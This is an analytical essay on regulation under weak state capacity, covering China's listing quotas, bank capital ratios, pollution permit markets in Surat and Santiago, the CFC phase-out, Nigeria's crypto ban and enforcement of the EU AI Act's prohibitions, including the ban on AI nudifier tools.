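China opened its stock exchanges in the early 1990s with almost none of this. Courts did little to protect investors, and the national securities regulator was new. From 1993 the central government decided how much stock companies could issue each year and divided the total among provinces and ministries. Officials there picked the companies and collected information about them, and the national regulator then reviewed their choices.

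Pistor and Xu (2005), in *Governing Stock Markets in Transition Economies*, argue that the quotas replaced some of the work of courts and inspectors. Provincial officials knew their local companies far better than Beijing did. They also had a reason to choose carefully, because a province whose companies did badly could expect a smaller quota later. Beijing could therefore police a few dozen governments instead of hundreds of companies, and it could punish them by withholding future listings, without going to court.

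Pistor and Xu present evidence that Beijing penalized regions, and the officials responsible, when companies from those regions failed. In *Beyond Law Enforcement* (2004), they also point out that Russia had better investor protection on paper than China, but its companies raised little money by selling new shares. China had more than 1,000 listed companies by 2000, which shows that a stock market can grow without strong courts. It doesn't show that investors were well protected. Most listed companies were state-owned, and investors may have bought the shares because they expected the government to prop the companies up.

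The quotas created new problems. A place on the exchange was worth a lot of money, so companies lobbied and bribed for it. Provinces favoured state-owned firms over private ones. They also had an incentive to make weak candidates look strong, since the money arrived at once and any penalty came later. Hongguang, a maker of television tubes in Chengdu, listed in 1997 after reporting a profit for a year in which it had lost money. A national securities law took effect in 1999, and the government phased out the quotas over the next two years in favour of direct review by the regulator.

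China took more than two decades longer to move from official review to registration, making the change for new listings in 2023, but it announced stricter controls in March 2024. Mahoney and Mei report that the volume of new share sales in the first quarter of 2024 was 65% lower than a year earlier and that 73 companies withdrew their applications.

### Do powerful bank supervisors make banks safer?

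Banking provides a broader test because nearly every country has both rules for banks and officials to supervise them. In *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, Barth, Caprio and Levine surveyed regulators in 107 countries. They used the answers to score countries on things like limits on banks' business, minimum capital, deposit insurance and government ownership. One score measured officials' legal powers, such as the power to order a bank to change its organization or stop paying dividends. Another measured how well outsiders could monitor banks, including whether banks needed outside audits and whether directors were liable for misleading information.

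They compared these scores with outcomes such as the amount of lending, banks' costs, the share of bad loans and the frequency of banking crises. Rules that forced accurate disclosure and encouraged private monitoring were associated with better results, but stronger official powers were not. In a 2006 book, Barth and colleagues extended the survey to about 150 countries and some 275 questions, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Rethinking Bank Regulation*, a review of the book. They found that greater supervisory power was associated with worse outcomes except where a country's other institutions were very good. They attribute this to some officials using their powers to help friends and political allies, for instance by steering loans to them.

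This would be bad news for a country that hopes to make up for weak courts with a powerful regulator. But these comparisons can mislead. Governments often strengthen supervision after a banking crisis, which makes strong powers look harmful when they are a response to the harm. The surveys also recorded which powers the law gave officials, not how well officials used them, and a country that demands honest accounts probably has other strengths that are hard to measure. Barth and colleagues called their first results tentative.

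Later findings are mixed. In 2008, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, Enrica Detragiache and Thierry Tressel found that banks were sounder in countries that required them to report accurately and regularly, which fits the original finding. In 2011, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache used a larger sample and a different measure of risk, and found no reliable link between bank soundness and any part of the international standards for supervision.

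A 2020 study by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser suggests that direct supervision can work. It looked at the largest banks in each American Federal Reserve district, which get more of supervisors' time than similar banks in districts where others are larger. The banks that got more time made safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less. American supervisors have far more staff and independence than most, though, so this does not contradict the finding about countries with weak institutions.

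Private monitoring has weaknesses too. Depositors have little reason to study a bank's accounts if the government has promised to repay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

### A simple ratio or a precise one

Regulators also limit how much banks can borrow by requiring them to hold capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. The simplest rule, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. A risk-weighted ratio counts safe assets at less than their full value, so a bank needs less capital for government bonds than for business loans. The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators mainly from large economies, built its 1988 standard around simple risk weights. Its second standard, Basel II, let large banks estimate many of the risks with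 their own models.

These weights can hide how little capital a bank has. Suppose a bank has $5 of capital and $100 of assets with an average weight of 70%. Its leverage ratio is 5%, and its risk-weighted ratio is 5 divided by 70, or 7.1%. If it cuts its capital to $3 and its average weight to 40%, its risk-weighted ratio rises to 7.5%, even though losing just over 3% of its assets would now wipe out its capital. Something like this happened before the 2008 crisis. The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes a chart of large international banks by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. The banks' average risk weights fell from just over 70% in 1994 to about 40% in 2011, while their assets rose from about 20 times capital to well over 30 times by the start of the crisis.

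Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, tested whether leverage ratios or risk-weighted ratios would have given a better warning of bank failure. Among about 100 of the world's largest banks, those that failed in the crisis had clearly lower leverage ratios beforehand than the survivors. Risk-weighted ratios did not reliably separate the two groups. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee, by adjusting its speed to keep the disc at a constant angle rather than calculating its flight. Haldane and Madouros argue that detailed formulas work badly when crises are rare, because there is too little data to estimate the weights. They also note that the Basel standards grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in the third version, and that the number of regulators in Britain grew far faster than employment in finance.

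Other researchers mostly agree about large banks. David Aikman and colleagues (2021) found that simple measures such as leverage often predicted the failure of large banks in the crisis better than complex ones. Yang's *Predicting bank failures*, a study of 417 failures between 2008 and 2012, found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, but that both were useful for smaller ones. Arturo Estrella and colleagues, however, found that the two ratios predicted American bank failures around 1990 equally well up to two years ahead, and that the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods.

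The main argument for complexity is that banks respond to the rule. Under a leverage ratio, a bank needs the same capital for 100 of government bonds paying 2% as for 100 of property loans paying 8%, so a bank at the limit can earn more by switching to the loans. American regulators saw this in the 1980s. After they set simple minimum ratios, some banks cut back on safe assets and sold guarantees that did not appear on their balance sheets. The 1988 risk weights were partly a response to this. A leverage ratio that worked as a predictor when few banks had to obey it may work less well as a limit.

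The effect seems real but small. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, found that European banks bound by a leverage ratio increased their risk-weighted assets by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets. The extra capital they had to hold more than offset the added risk, so they became less likely to fail.

Basel III therefore uses both ratios. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, explain that the risk-weighted ratio discourages risky assets, while the simple leverage ratio limits a bank's overall size relative to its capital. Using both makes sense for a regulator with the staff to check them. A regulator with few specialists can check a leverage ratio from a balance sheet but cannot easily check a bank's own risk model. Neither ratio helps if the balance sheet is false,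 because a bank that records bad loans as good ones will look well capitalized on both, and officials may have to inspect the loans to find out.

### Why poorer countries adopted Basel rules

The Basel standards are not binding on countries outside the committee, and many of those countries have few supervisors. Even so, 81 jurisdictions reported taking steps towards at least one part of Basel III, according to *Basel standards and developing countries*, an article on MFW4A, a site about African finance. They usually picked the easier parts. The research, by Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, found that they preferred Basel II's standard formulas to banks' own models, and Basel III's leverage ratio to its complicated liquidity rules.

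Even the easier parts took money and staff, and a leverage ratio alone would have needed less of both. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, edited by Emily Jones, uses studies of eleven countries to explain why governments went further. Politicians wanted foreign investors to see their country as well run. Banks that hoped to open branches abroad wanted a home regulator that foreign officials would trust, and regulators cared what their counterparts elsewhere thought of them. Rwanda, which wanted to become a regional financial centre, adopted the standards eagerly. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out and directed much of its lending, had little to gain from the standards and mostly did not adopt them.

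These reasons resemble the ones that lead governments to copy the form of foreign institutions without being able to run them. But adopting Basel rules could be rational for a country that got more foreign investment as a result, even if its officials could not fully enforce them. Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019) warn in *Mind the gap* that adopting the standards off the shelf carries substantial costs and risks for low-income countries. Checking banks' risk calculations also takes officials' time away from other supervision, such as checking whether a bank has lent too much to its owners.

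The calculations may not add much information either. Basel II's standard formulas use credit ratings to set the weights for loans to companies, but few companies in poor countries have a rating. Loans to unrated companies normally get a weight of 100%, so a bank that lends mainly to them has to do much more paperwork but needs about as much capital as it would under a simple ratio set at the same level.

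## Must a weak environmental regulator start with simple rules?

Poorer countries got ambitious advice about pollution as well as banking. In the 1990s the World Bank and other donors urged them to put a price on pollution. A state can charge factories for each unit they emit, or it can cap total emissions and issue tradable permits up to the cap, which factories can buy and sell. Either way, the factories that can clean up most cheaply should do most of the cleaning. But many of the regulators who got this advice could not yet enforce an ordinary limit on emissions.

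In 2002 Clifford Russell and Ruth Greenspan Bell, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* that most of these countries should start with simpler rules. Their article, *Environmental Policy for Developing Countries*, describes a ladder of rules that states can climb as their capacity grows.

### The ladder

Under Russell and Bell's proposal, countries with the least capacity would require factories to install particular equipment, chosen because officials can easily check it. Countries with a little more experience would limit discharges to what good equipment can achieve, as American water pollution law does, or use standards that an inspector can judge quickly, such as limits on how thick a chimney's smoke can be. They could also charge deposits on products like car batteries and tyres, refunded when people return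 them. Only the most capable states would use tradable permits and charges per unit of pollution.

| Rule | What the factory must do | What officials must know |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment requirement | Install a particular device | Whether the device is there and working |
| Discharge limit | Keep its emissions below a limit | What the factory emits when they check |
| Tradable permits or a charge | Hold a permit or pay for every unit | What the factory emitted over the whole period |

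An official can see in one visit whether a factory has a filter, but to run a permit market, the state must know how much each factory emitted over weeks or months, including when no inspector was there. It also needs records good enough to stop a factory from selling a permit and then using it.

Russell and Vaughan, in *The Choice of Pollution Control Policy Instruments in Developing Countries*, explain how a state would move from simple rules to more flexible ones. As officials get better at monitoring discharges and their morale improves, the state replaces the equipment requirement with a limit that the equipment could meet, so factories can look for a cheaper method. When its measurements and records are good enough, it lets factories trade pollution permits. The United States took roughly this path. Its main environmental laws of the early 1970s did not use market instruments. Officials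 began to let firms trade air pollution permits in the 1980s, and a large market in sulphur dioxide permits for power plants, which used expensive continuous monitors, opened only in 1995.

The ladder assumes that regulators learn by enforcing rules they can manage. A regulator that succeeds with an equipment rule gains skills and confidence, while one that starts with a permit market may fail publicly and learn little. Starting with simple rules is meant to avoid premature load bearing, in which an agency is given tasks it can't yet handle.

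### Emissions trading after communism

Russell and Bell's main evidence comes from Central and Eastern Europe, where market instruments had mostly failed to take hold more than a decade after communist rule ended, even though the region had industry, strong universities, trained civil servants and existing pollution rules. Communist governments had even charged factories for pollution, but the charges did little to change behaviour because state-owned factories paid them from budgets that the state could top up. Donors promoted emissions trading after 1989, and Poland, the Czech Republic and Kazakhstan ran demonstrations with a handful of managed trades.

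Bell explained why in an article for Resources for the Future, an American research institute. Regulators in the former Soviet bloc had mostly measured the surrounding air, not what came out of each chimney, so they could not be sure what a particular factory emitted. They could estimate it from the sulphur in the factory's coal, but only if they trusted the factory to maintain and run its cleaning equipment. Permit buyers could not rely on the courts to protect them if a deal went wrong. Factories also had little reason to trade. A permit is attractive if it costs less than cleaning up, but these factories were spending little on cleaning up and did not expect anyone to make them do it.

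Politics weakened the pollution charges as well. Poland reduced its charges in the mid-1990s after industry protested against increases that might have changed its behaviour. Inflation eroded the value of Russia's charges. Most of the region's environmental improvement came from the collapse of unproductive heavy industry, although Poland also invested heavily in cleaning up and Hungary became more energy-efficient.

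This record is good evidence that a state cannot start a permit market without knowing what factories emit, but it is weaker evidence for the ladder, because it doesn't show that simpler rules would have worked. Bell herself wrote that environmental enforcement in most of these countries was no stricter than under communism, and perhaps weaker. A factory that expected no penalty for exceeding a limit might have ignored an equipment rule too.

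### Would a market need fewer officials?

Theodore Panayotou, a Harvard economist, thought that a shortage of skilled officials gave weak states more reason to use market instruments. In *Economic Instruments for Environmental Management and Sustainable Development* (1994), a paper for the UN Environment Programme, he argued that these instruments usually have "lower institutional and human resource requirements" than conventional rules. He had written in 1991 that conventional rules require officials to master the production and cleaning methods of hundreds of industries. With a pollution charge, officials only have to measure emissions and send a bill.

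Russell and Vaughan reply that Panayotou takes the measurement of emissions for granted. A factory can cheat on a charge by under-reporting its emissions, just as it can cheat on a limit, and catching either takes the same monitoring. Total charges would usually be larger than fines for breaking a limit, so factories would have more reason to bribe the officials who calculate them. Bell, in *Culture and History Count*, adds that many developing countries lack working courts and experience with markets, and that both take a long time to develop.

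Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different kinds of information. Panayotou is right that under a charge, officials don't need to know each factory's costs, which is also Kaplow and Shavell's main argument for taxes. But this helps little if the regulator cannot measure emissions. So whether a market needs fewer officials depends mainly on how much work it takes to measure emissions.

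### What the studies found

*Efficacy of Command-and-Control and Market-Based Environmental Regulation in Developing Countries* (Blackman, Li and Liu, 2018) reviews studies that carefully measured the effects of pollution rules. It covers only rules that regulators have to enforce, and leaves out the formerly communist countries. Some benefit was found in 24 of the 32 studies of conventional rules (75%) and five of the eight studies of market instruments (63%). The difference means very little, because one more success among the eight would have made the two shares equal.

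The overall success rate of 73% is almost certainly too high for developing countries as a whole. Researchers can study only countries with usable data, which tend to have better regulators. China, Mexico and Chile account for 32 of the 40 studies, and none covers an African country. Journals are also more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Of the eight studies of market-based rules, six examine China's pollution charges and two examine a single permit market in Chile. None of the studies tests whether a country would have done better with the other type of rule.

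Most of the Chinese studies found that higher charges led factories to pollute less. In one, a 1% higher charge was associated with 1% less water pollution. But factories reported their own emissions for officials to verify, and another study found that inspections increased reported emissions. Some factories may have been hiding part of their pollution.

Conventional rules can fail even when they are easy to check. In 1989 Mexico City began barring cars from the roads one weekday a week, according to the last digit of their number plates. A police officer could spot a violation at a glance, but many households got around the rule by buying a second car, often an old and polluting one. A 2008 study found no overall improvement in air quality. Similar rules worked better in Beijing and Quito, possibly because enforcement was strict and a second car cost more. Mexico City could easily check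 whether a car was on the road on a banned day, but this check did not measure how much pollution drivers caused.

### The permit market in Surat

The best test of the ladder comes from Surat, an industrial city of 7 million people in the Indian state of Gujarat. India already had the two lower steps. Factories had to install cleaning equipment, and inspectors occasionally checked that their chimney gas met a dust limit, usually 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

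The equipment rule worked in the sense that every factory surveyed had some cleaning device. But about 30% of the factories still exceeded the dust limit, because officials could not make sure that factories ran the devices properly between visits. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, could close a factory, but such a severe penalty was hard to impose, so most routine violators had little to fear.

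Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the board to test a permit market (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, 2025). The board ordered 318 large factories, nearly all of them burning coal, to install devices that measure dust continuously. The researchers then randomly assigned 162 of them to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules.

The board capped the total dust that factories in the market could emit in each period of four to six weeks, and issued one permit per kilogram. It gave out 80% of the permits free and offered the rest at auction, and the factories then traded among themselves. It kept the price between 5 and 100 rupees by promising to buy permits at the lower price and sell them at the higher one. If a factory had too few permits at the end of a period, the board took 200 rupees for each kilogram its permits didn't cover from a deposit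 the factory had paid in advance.

Over ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021, factories in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, or 97% without the extra permits the board gave to factories that had been closed after a Covid lockdown. Before the market, 66% of the same factories had met the old dust limit. These rates measure different things, because a factory in the market could comply by buying permits instead of cleaning up.

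Emissions are a fairer comparison. Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30% less dust than those under the old rules, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. Part of this reduction came from better compliance and part from the cap, which turned out to be stricter than the old limits. The board learned from the low permit prices that factories could cut dust cheaply, so it lowered the cap from 280 tonnes a month to 170. Kaplow and Shavell expected regulators to learn from taxes in much the same way.

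The market also cut the cost of reaching the same level of emissions by about 11%. Suppose removing another kilogram of dust costs one factory 6 rupees and a second factory 14. If the first removes an extra kilogram and sells the second a permit for 10, both are 4 rupees better off and the total amount of dust is the same. The 11% is an estimate from the factories' 8,433 bids for permits and covers the cost of running cleaning equipment, not of buying it.

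This saving would not pay for the monitors. Greenstone and colleagues put the cost of monitoring at about $5,000 a year per factory. With emissions 30% lower, the market would save a typical factory only about $650 a year compared with the old rules. The case for the market therefore depends on its health benefits. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that longer lives from cleaner air would be worth at least 25 times what it would cost to extend the market to all 906 eligible factories in the city.

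### Nine years of preparation

The researchers first proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators in 2010, when India had no technical standards for continuous monitors. A panel drafted the standards in 2013. Gujarat then required factories to install the monitors, and a new private industry had to develop to fit and maintain them. The board also needed legal rules, training for its officials and the factories, and a trading platform, which a subsidiary of a commodity exchange provided. The state formally established the market in June 2019. Factories practised trading with fake money for two periods before the first real one, which the board delayed by two weeks so that factories could calibrate their monitors.

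The board then punished the first violators, two factories that were short of permits at the end of the first period. One paid the fine and topped up its deposit. The other was short by 3,260 kilograms and had not paid the required deposit, so the board closed it. It reopened two weeks later, after paying 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. Greenstone and colleagues think compliance was high because factories saw that penalties were immediate and that officials could not choose their size.

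Permits never sold for more than about 16 rupees, so a factory certain to be caught would much rather buy one than pay the 200-rupee fine. If officials had caught only one missing permit in twenty, the expected fine would have been 10 rupees, and cheating would sometimes have been cheaper. Continuous monitoring made detection so likely that an ordinary fine was enough.

But in an earlier trial, installing the monitors alone had no effect on emissions, because under the old rules officials could punish a factory only on the basis of samples they took in person. Until the Surat market gave the monitors' readings legal force, officials could use them to decide where to inspect, but not to impose a fine. India has required monitors at large plants in 17 industries since 2014 with the same restriction, and regulators still make little use of the readings in enforcement.

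### Gaps in the measurements

Polluters take advantage of weak measurement. In Mexico City, about 10% of car owners cheated on emissions tests, often by bribing technicians to test a clean car in place of theirs. Greenstone and colleagues cite this research and a 2021 study by Zou as evidence that poor or corrupted monitoring undermines regulation. Russell and Vaughan point out a similar weakness in inspections that factories know about in advance, which show what a factory can achieve when prepared rather than what it normally does.

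Data from continuous monitors can also have gaps, since a factory can switch a monitor off or blame a bad internet connection. The market's rules replaced missing readings with high estimates, which rose as more data went missing. Factories in the market had to buy permits for these estimated emissions, and they reported more consistently than factories outside it.

The rule also caught factories that were not at fault. When the market reopened after the lockdown, high estimated emissions would have put 37 factories in violation. Many were not operating, so the board gave them extra permits. That was fair, but it brought back some of the discretion that the automatic rules were supposed to remove.

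### Chile's market in boilers

In the 1990s, Santiago, Chile, set up a permit market for dust although it could not measure emissions well enough to trade them. It used the capacity of each factory's boiler as a proxy, because officials could determine that far more easily than they could track emissions.

The proxy removed the incentive to use the cheapest ways of cutting pollution. Most dust control happens after the fuel has burned. Suppose two factories have identical boilers, and one runs a filter that catches 90% of its dust. In a market for emissions, the factory with the filter would need a tenth as many permits as the other. In Santiago both needed the same number, so the filter saved its owner nothing on permits. A factory got no credit for switching to a cleaner fuel either.

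Surat's records give an idea of how inaccurately boiler capacity can predict emissions. The board allocated free permits by boiler capacity because it was the best available guide to what each factory would emit. Most factories then emitted between half and twice their free allocation. Trading accounts for some of that spread, but factories also differed in how hard they ran their boilers and how well they cleaned the gas. In Surat these errors affected only how many free permits a factory got, since it still had to hold enough permits to cover its measured emissions.

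Blackman and colleagues found two careful studies of the scheme, and both attribute the improvement in Santiago's air to factories switching to natural gas as it became cheaper, although supporters credited the market. The switch made boiler size an even worse guide to pollution, and the market eventually closed.

The permit program had other problems besides the proxy. Factories had an incentive to overstate their original emissions to get more free permits, and the government issued far too many. Officials failed to reconcile permits with emissions, and factories complained that the monitoring schedule and the penalties were unclear. Better measurement would have helped with some of these problems, but not with the unclear penalties.

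### Rule or measurement?

Greenstone and colleagues conclude that industrial air pollution stays high in countries like India mainly because monitoring and enforcement are expensive, not because cleaning up is. Their experiment supports this, but it cannot show that trading was essential. The market limited total dust instead of its concentration during a visit, made fines automatic, and let factories trade permits. No group of factories had automatic fines without trading. A plain limit on each factory's total dust, enforced with the same monitors and fines, might have cut pollution almost as much, at a somewhat higher cost.

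Better information has also improved compliance with India's conventional rules, as in an earlier Gujarat experiment that gave private auditors more reason to report honestly. So the main obstacle in Surat was probably the lack of measurements that officials could use to impose penalties, rather than the type of rule.

This supports part of Russell and Bell's argument. Surat already had the equipment rule, and it opened its market only after it could measure emissions. But it had not first got factories to comply reliably with discharge limits, since about a third of those that later joined the market were breaking them. A state may be able to skip a step if it builds the measurement system that the next step needs.

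Not every regulator can copy Surat's approach. Gujarat's regulator had help from outside researchers for a decade, and it started with a few hundred large factories at fixed addresses. Monitoring that costs $5,000 a year would make little sense for thousands of small workshops, many of them unregistered. For those workshops, requiring a particular fuel or device may remain the best available rule for a long time.

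A weak regulator can still use prices if it charges for something easy to measure. Russell and Vaughan suggest taxing polluting inputs, such as the sulphur in coal, and giving refunds to factories that can show they removed the pollution from their emissions. The tax would be as simple as a crude limit, since officials would only need to know how much coal a factory bought and how much sulphur it contained. The factory would have to prove that its equipment worked, so a regulator with few inspectors could refuse a doubtful claim instead of having to catch a violation.

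## When can a ban work without many inspectors?

If a state taxes the sulphur in coal, officials don't have to measure what leaves the chimney. Banning a product can save them even more work, because they only have to find out whether anyone still makes, sells or uses it, though how hard that is depends on the product.

Four conditions make it easier to enforce a ban with few inspectors. If outsiders can see violations, customers and rivals will detect many of them. If there are few suppliers, a handful of officials can watch them all. If buyers have good substitutes, few will pay a smuggler. And if the ban blocks little legitimate use, officials will have few exemption requests to judge. The formal case for bright-line rules assumes that violations are visible, but the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals mostly worked without meeting that condition.

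### Few factories, many refrigerators

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The world made about a million tonnes a year before the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty under which rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

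Hardly anyone could tell which gas was inside a refrigerator, but nearly all CFCs came from a small number of chemical plants, so governments could monitor the plants instead of inspecting refrigerators. Five companies made CFCs in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. DuPont was developing substitutes and came to support the phase-out. Members of the Montreal Protocol also stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and a fund helped factories in poorer countries to convert.

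The ban on CFCs hurt some legitimate users. Asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug, so governments exempted them for years while companies redesigned them. When the American exemption for the most common inhaler ended in 2008, the cheap generic versions disappeared, and insured patients' average cost per prescription rose to about $25, from about $14 in 2004.

Smuggling grew in the mid-1990s because older cars and refrigerators still needed refills and factories in several countries were still making the gas. In the United States, smugglers also avoided a tax of $5.35 a pound. Estimates of the illegal trade at its peak reach about 20,000 tonnes a year, which was about 2% of annual world production before the treaty but a much larger share of the trade that remained.

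In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012 than before, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using the gas because it was cheap. China cracked down, and by 2019 world emissions were back to about their earlier level. The treaty had no inspectors in those factories, but scientists were able to detect the violation after about six years because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample.

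### Nigeria's ban on banking for cryptocurrency

In February 2021 Nigeria's central bank barred banks from dealing in cryptocurrencies or helping others to do so, citing money laundering and terrorism financing, according to Reuters' *Nigeria central bank lifts ban on crypto trading* (2023). Like the makers of CFCs, the banks were few and easy to watch. But people could still trade on peer-to-peer platforms, where a buyer sends money straight to a seller and the platform then releases the coins it has been holding. To the bank, this looks like any other payment between two people.

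S&P Global reported in 2022 that Nigeria's clampdown on cryptocurrency had pushed users on to peer-to-peer platforms. By 2023 the country had the highest peer-to-peer trading volume in the world, according to a Chainalysis ranking that African Business' *Resistance is futile* (2024) attributes partly to the ban. Nigeria's total cryptocurrency transactions grew by 9% to $56.7 billion in the year to June 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Central Bank of Nigeria Lifts Ban on Transacting in Crypto*. The ban may have slowed that growth, but it left a very large trade in place.

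Nigerians had poor substitutes for cryptocurrency. They bought it partly because inflation was high, the naira was losing value and many of them had little access to ordinary financial services. The central bank could not fix any of these problems by giving banks instructions.

The ban may also have held back a better rule. Nigeria's securities regulator published rules for digital assets in 2022 but did not implement them, and the International Bar Association's *An overview of Nigeria’s dynamic cryptocurrency regulatory landscape* concludes that the central bank's hostility was one reason. The central bank reversed its position in December 2023. PwC's *CBN Guidelines on Operations of Bank Accounts for Virtual Assets Service Providers* explains that banks could then open accounts for cryptocurrency firms licensed by the securities regulator, but still could not trade cryptocurrency for themselves.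 Weak enforcement was probably not the only cause of the reversal, because a new government had taken office that year.

### Why a ban can cost more than a tax

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) explains how a ban can draw more resources into the trade it is meant to shrink when demand is strong. Seizing goods and punishing sellers makes selling more expensive, so sellers raise their prices. If buyers cut back only a little, they spend more in total than before. Where sellers compete, that money goes to cover the costs of production, hiding, lost shipments and punishment.

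Suppose a legal product costs 10 to make and sells for 10, and people buy 100 units. A ban raises the cost of supplying it to 40. The table compares this with a tax of 30, which produces the same price. "Few substitutes" means a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 0.5%, roughly what studies find for illegal drugs, though the estimates vary widely. "Good substitutes" means the same rise cuts purchases by about 2%.

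| Policy | Units sold | Sellers' costs, excluding tax | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ban, few substitutes | 50 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Tax of 30, few substitutes | 50 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Ban, good substitutes | 6 | 250 | 0 |

With few substitutes, the ban and the tax both halve use, but the ban doubles what society spends on supply while the tax halves it. Either way, buyers give up 50 units that were worth 1,000 to them. The ban also adds 1,000 in sellers' costs, so it is worthwhile only if each of those units would have done more than 40 of harm. The tax saves 500 in production costs, so it is worthwhile if each would have done more than 10. With good substitutes, the ban works well even though sellers' costs per unit are the same, because most customers leave.

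Becker and colleagues add that a tax could cut use further than a ban. If the state threatens untaxed sellers as severely as it would have threatened everyone under a ban, a legal seller paying slightly less than 30 in tax can undercut them. Underground sellers then go out of business or become legal, and officials have few people left to catch. This contradicts Glaeser and Shleifer's case for simple limits, which Becker and colleagues argue mostly ignored the work of finding illegal producers. The disagreement is largely about how visible violations are, since finding a liquor shop open on a Sunday takes no effort and finding a hidden laboratory takes a great deal.

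This result assumes that making a product illegal does not by itself put buyers off. That may be roughly true of addictive drugs, but a bank or a large software company will often drop a product as soon as a lawyer says it is unlawful. Sellers with a lot to lose leave the market first, and others take their place. When the United States banned alcohol, most legal brewers and distillers left the business, and firms better at evading or bribing the police replaced them.

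### The EU's first prohibitions

The EU introduced its AI bans before almost everything else in the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, lists nine prohibited practices. Eight have been banned since February 2025 and the ninth since December 2026. Outsiders could notice some breaches much more easily than others.

| Prohibited practice | Who might notice a breach | What they could not easily see |
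|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation or deception | Users, after suffering harm | Whether the system caused it |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Relatives and carers | Whether the system caused the harm |
| Social scoring | People refused a service | How the score was made |
| Predicting that an individual will commit a crime | Police staff, defence lawyers | How far officers relied on the prediction |
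| Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping | Customers of the database | Where the pictures came from |
| Emotion recognition at work or school | Staff and pupils, if told | What the software infers from a camera |
| Sorting people by traits such as race, using their bodies or faces | The firm's own employees | What the software infers |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Passers-by, who see a camera | Whether software is matching faces |
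| Sexual images without consent, or of child abuse | Victims, and people who try the tool | Whether an adult consented |

Most of these practices take place inside a company or a police force, so inspectors would depend heavily on employees for information. Several bans also have exceptions. For instance, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, so an official who finds the software still has to ask what it is for.

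Nobody had the job of policing the EU's first AI bans until enforcement began in August 2026, 18 months after they took effect, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of bans. Some companies may have stopped the banned practices anyway, but nobody appears to have counted them. When the Commission asked governments whether to change the list, most saw no need and said they lacked the practical experience to judge.

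Fines can now reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can have a system corrected, withdrawn or recalled, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The AI Office has been able to investigate prohibited practices since August, according to Wilson Sonsini. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have been fined for a prohibited practice. National governments had begun comparing their experience of the bans at a meeting in November, according to Uuk.

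### Why the EU banned "nudifiers"

The ninth ban came from a scandal in which users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that 57 members of the European Parliament asked for a ban in January 2026 and pointed out that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for reviewing the list of bans. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the national governments both wrote a ban into their positions in March, although the Commission's proposal had not included one.

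The Commission's review, published in May, supported them. It drew on 3,791 AI incidents from an OECD database, about a fifth of which either fell under the existing bans or were serious enough to consider for them. Tools for making sexual deepfakes stood out. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover these tools, because they alter a picture of the victim rather than manipulate the victim into doing anything. However, the database relies mostly on news stories, so it would contain far more cases of fake nudes than of, say, secret emotion recognition in a warehouse.

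The ban on AI nudifiers meets the conditions better than most. Victims often find the pictures, and anyone can search for apps that offer to undress people. Legitimate users lose little, since ordinary image generators remain legal. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament, argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that most providers already block such images and would face little extra cost. But there are many suppliers, and they are often small. The lower of the two fine ceilings applies to small businesses, so an app with €2 million in turnover risks a fine of at most €140,000.

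The ban is easy to apply to apps built to undress people, because officials can recognise them from their advertising. It is harder to apply to general image generators, which it covers only if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce images of undressed people and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) states that adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce misuse, taking account of how the developer releases the system. To judge this, officials need people who can test a model and know what its competitors do. Testers also need a defence under national law when they check for child abuse images, because making such images is otherwise a crime.

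The Act mostly excludes private users, because its duties don't apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model at home is a matter for criminal law. Regulators can then focus on the businesses that users depend on, such as app shops and websites, which are much easier to find.

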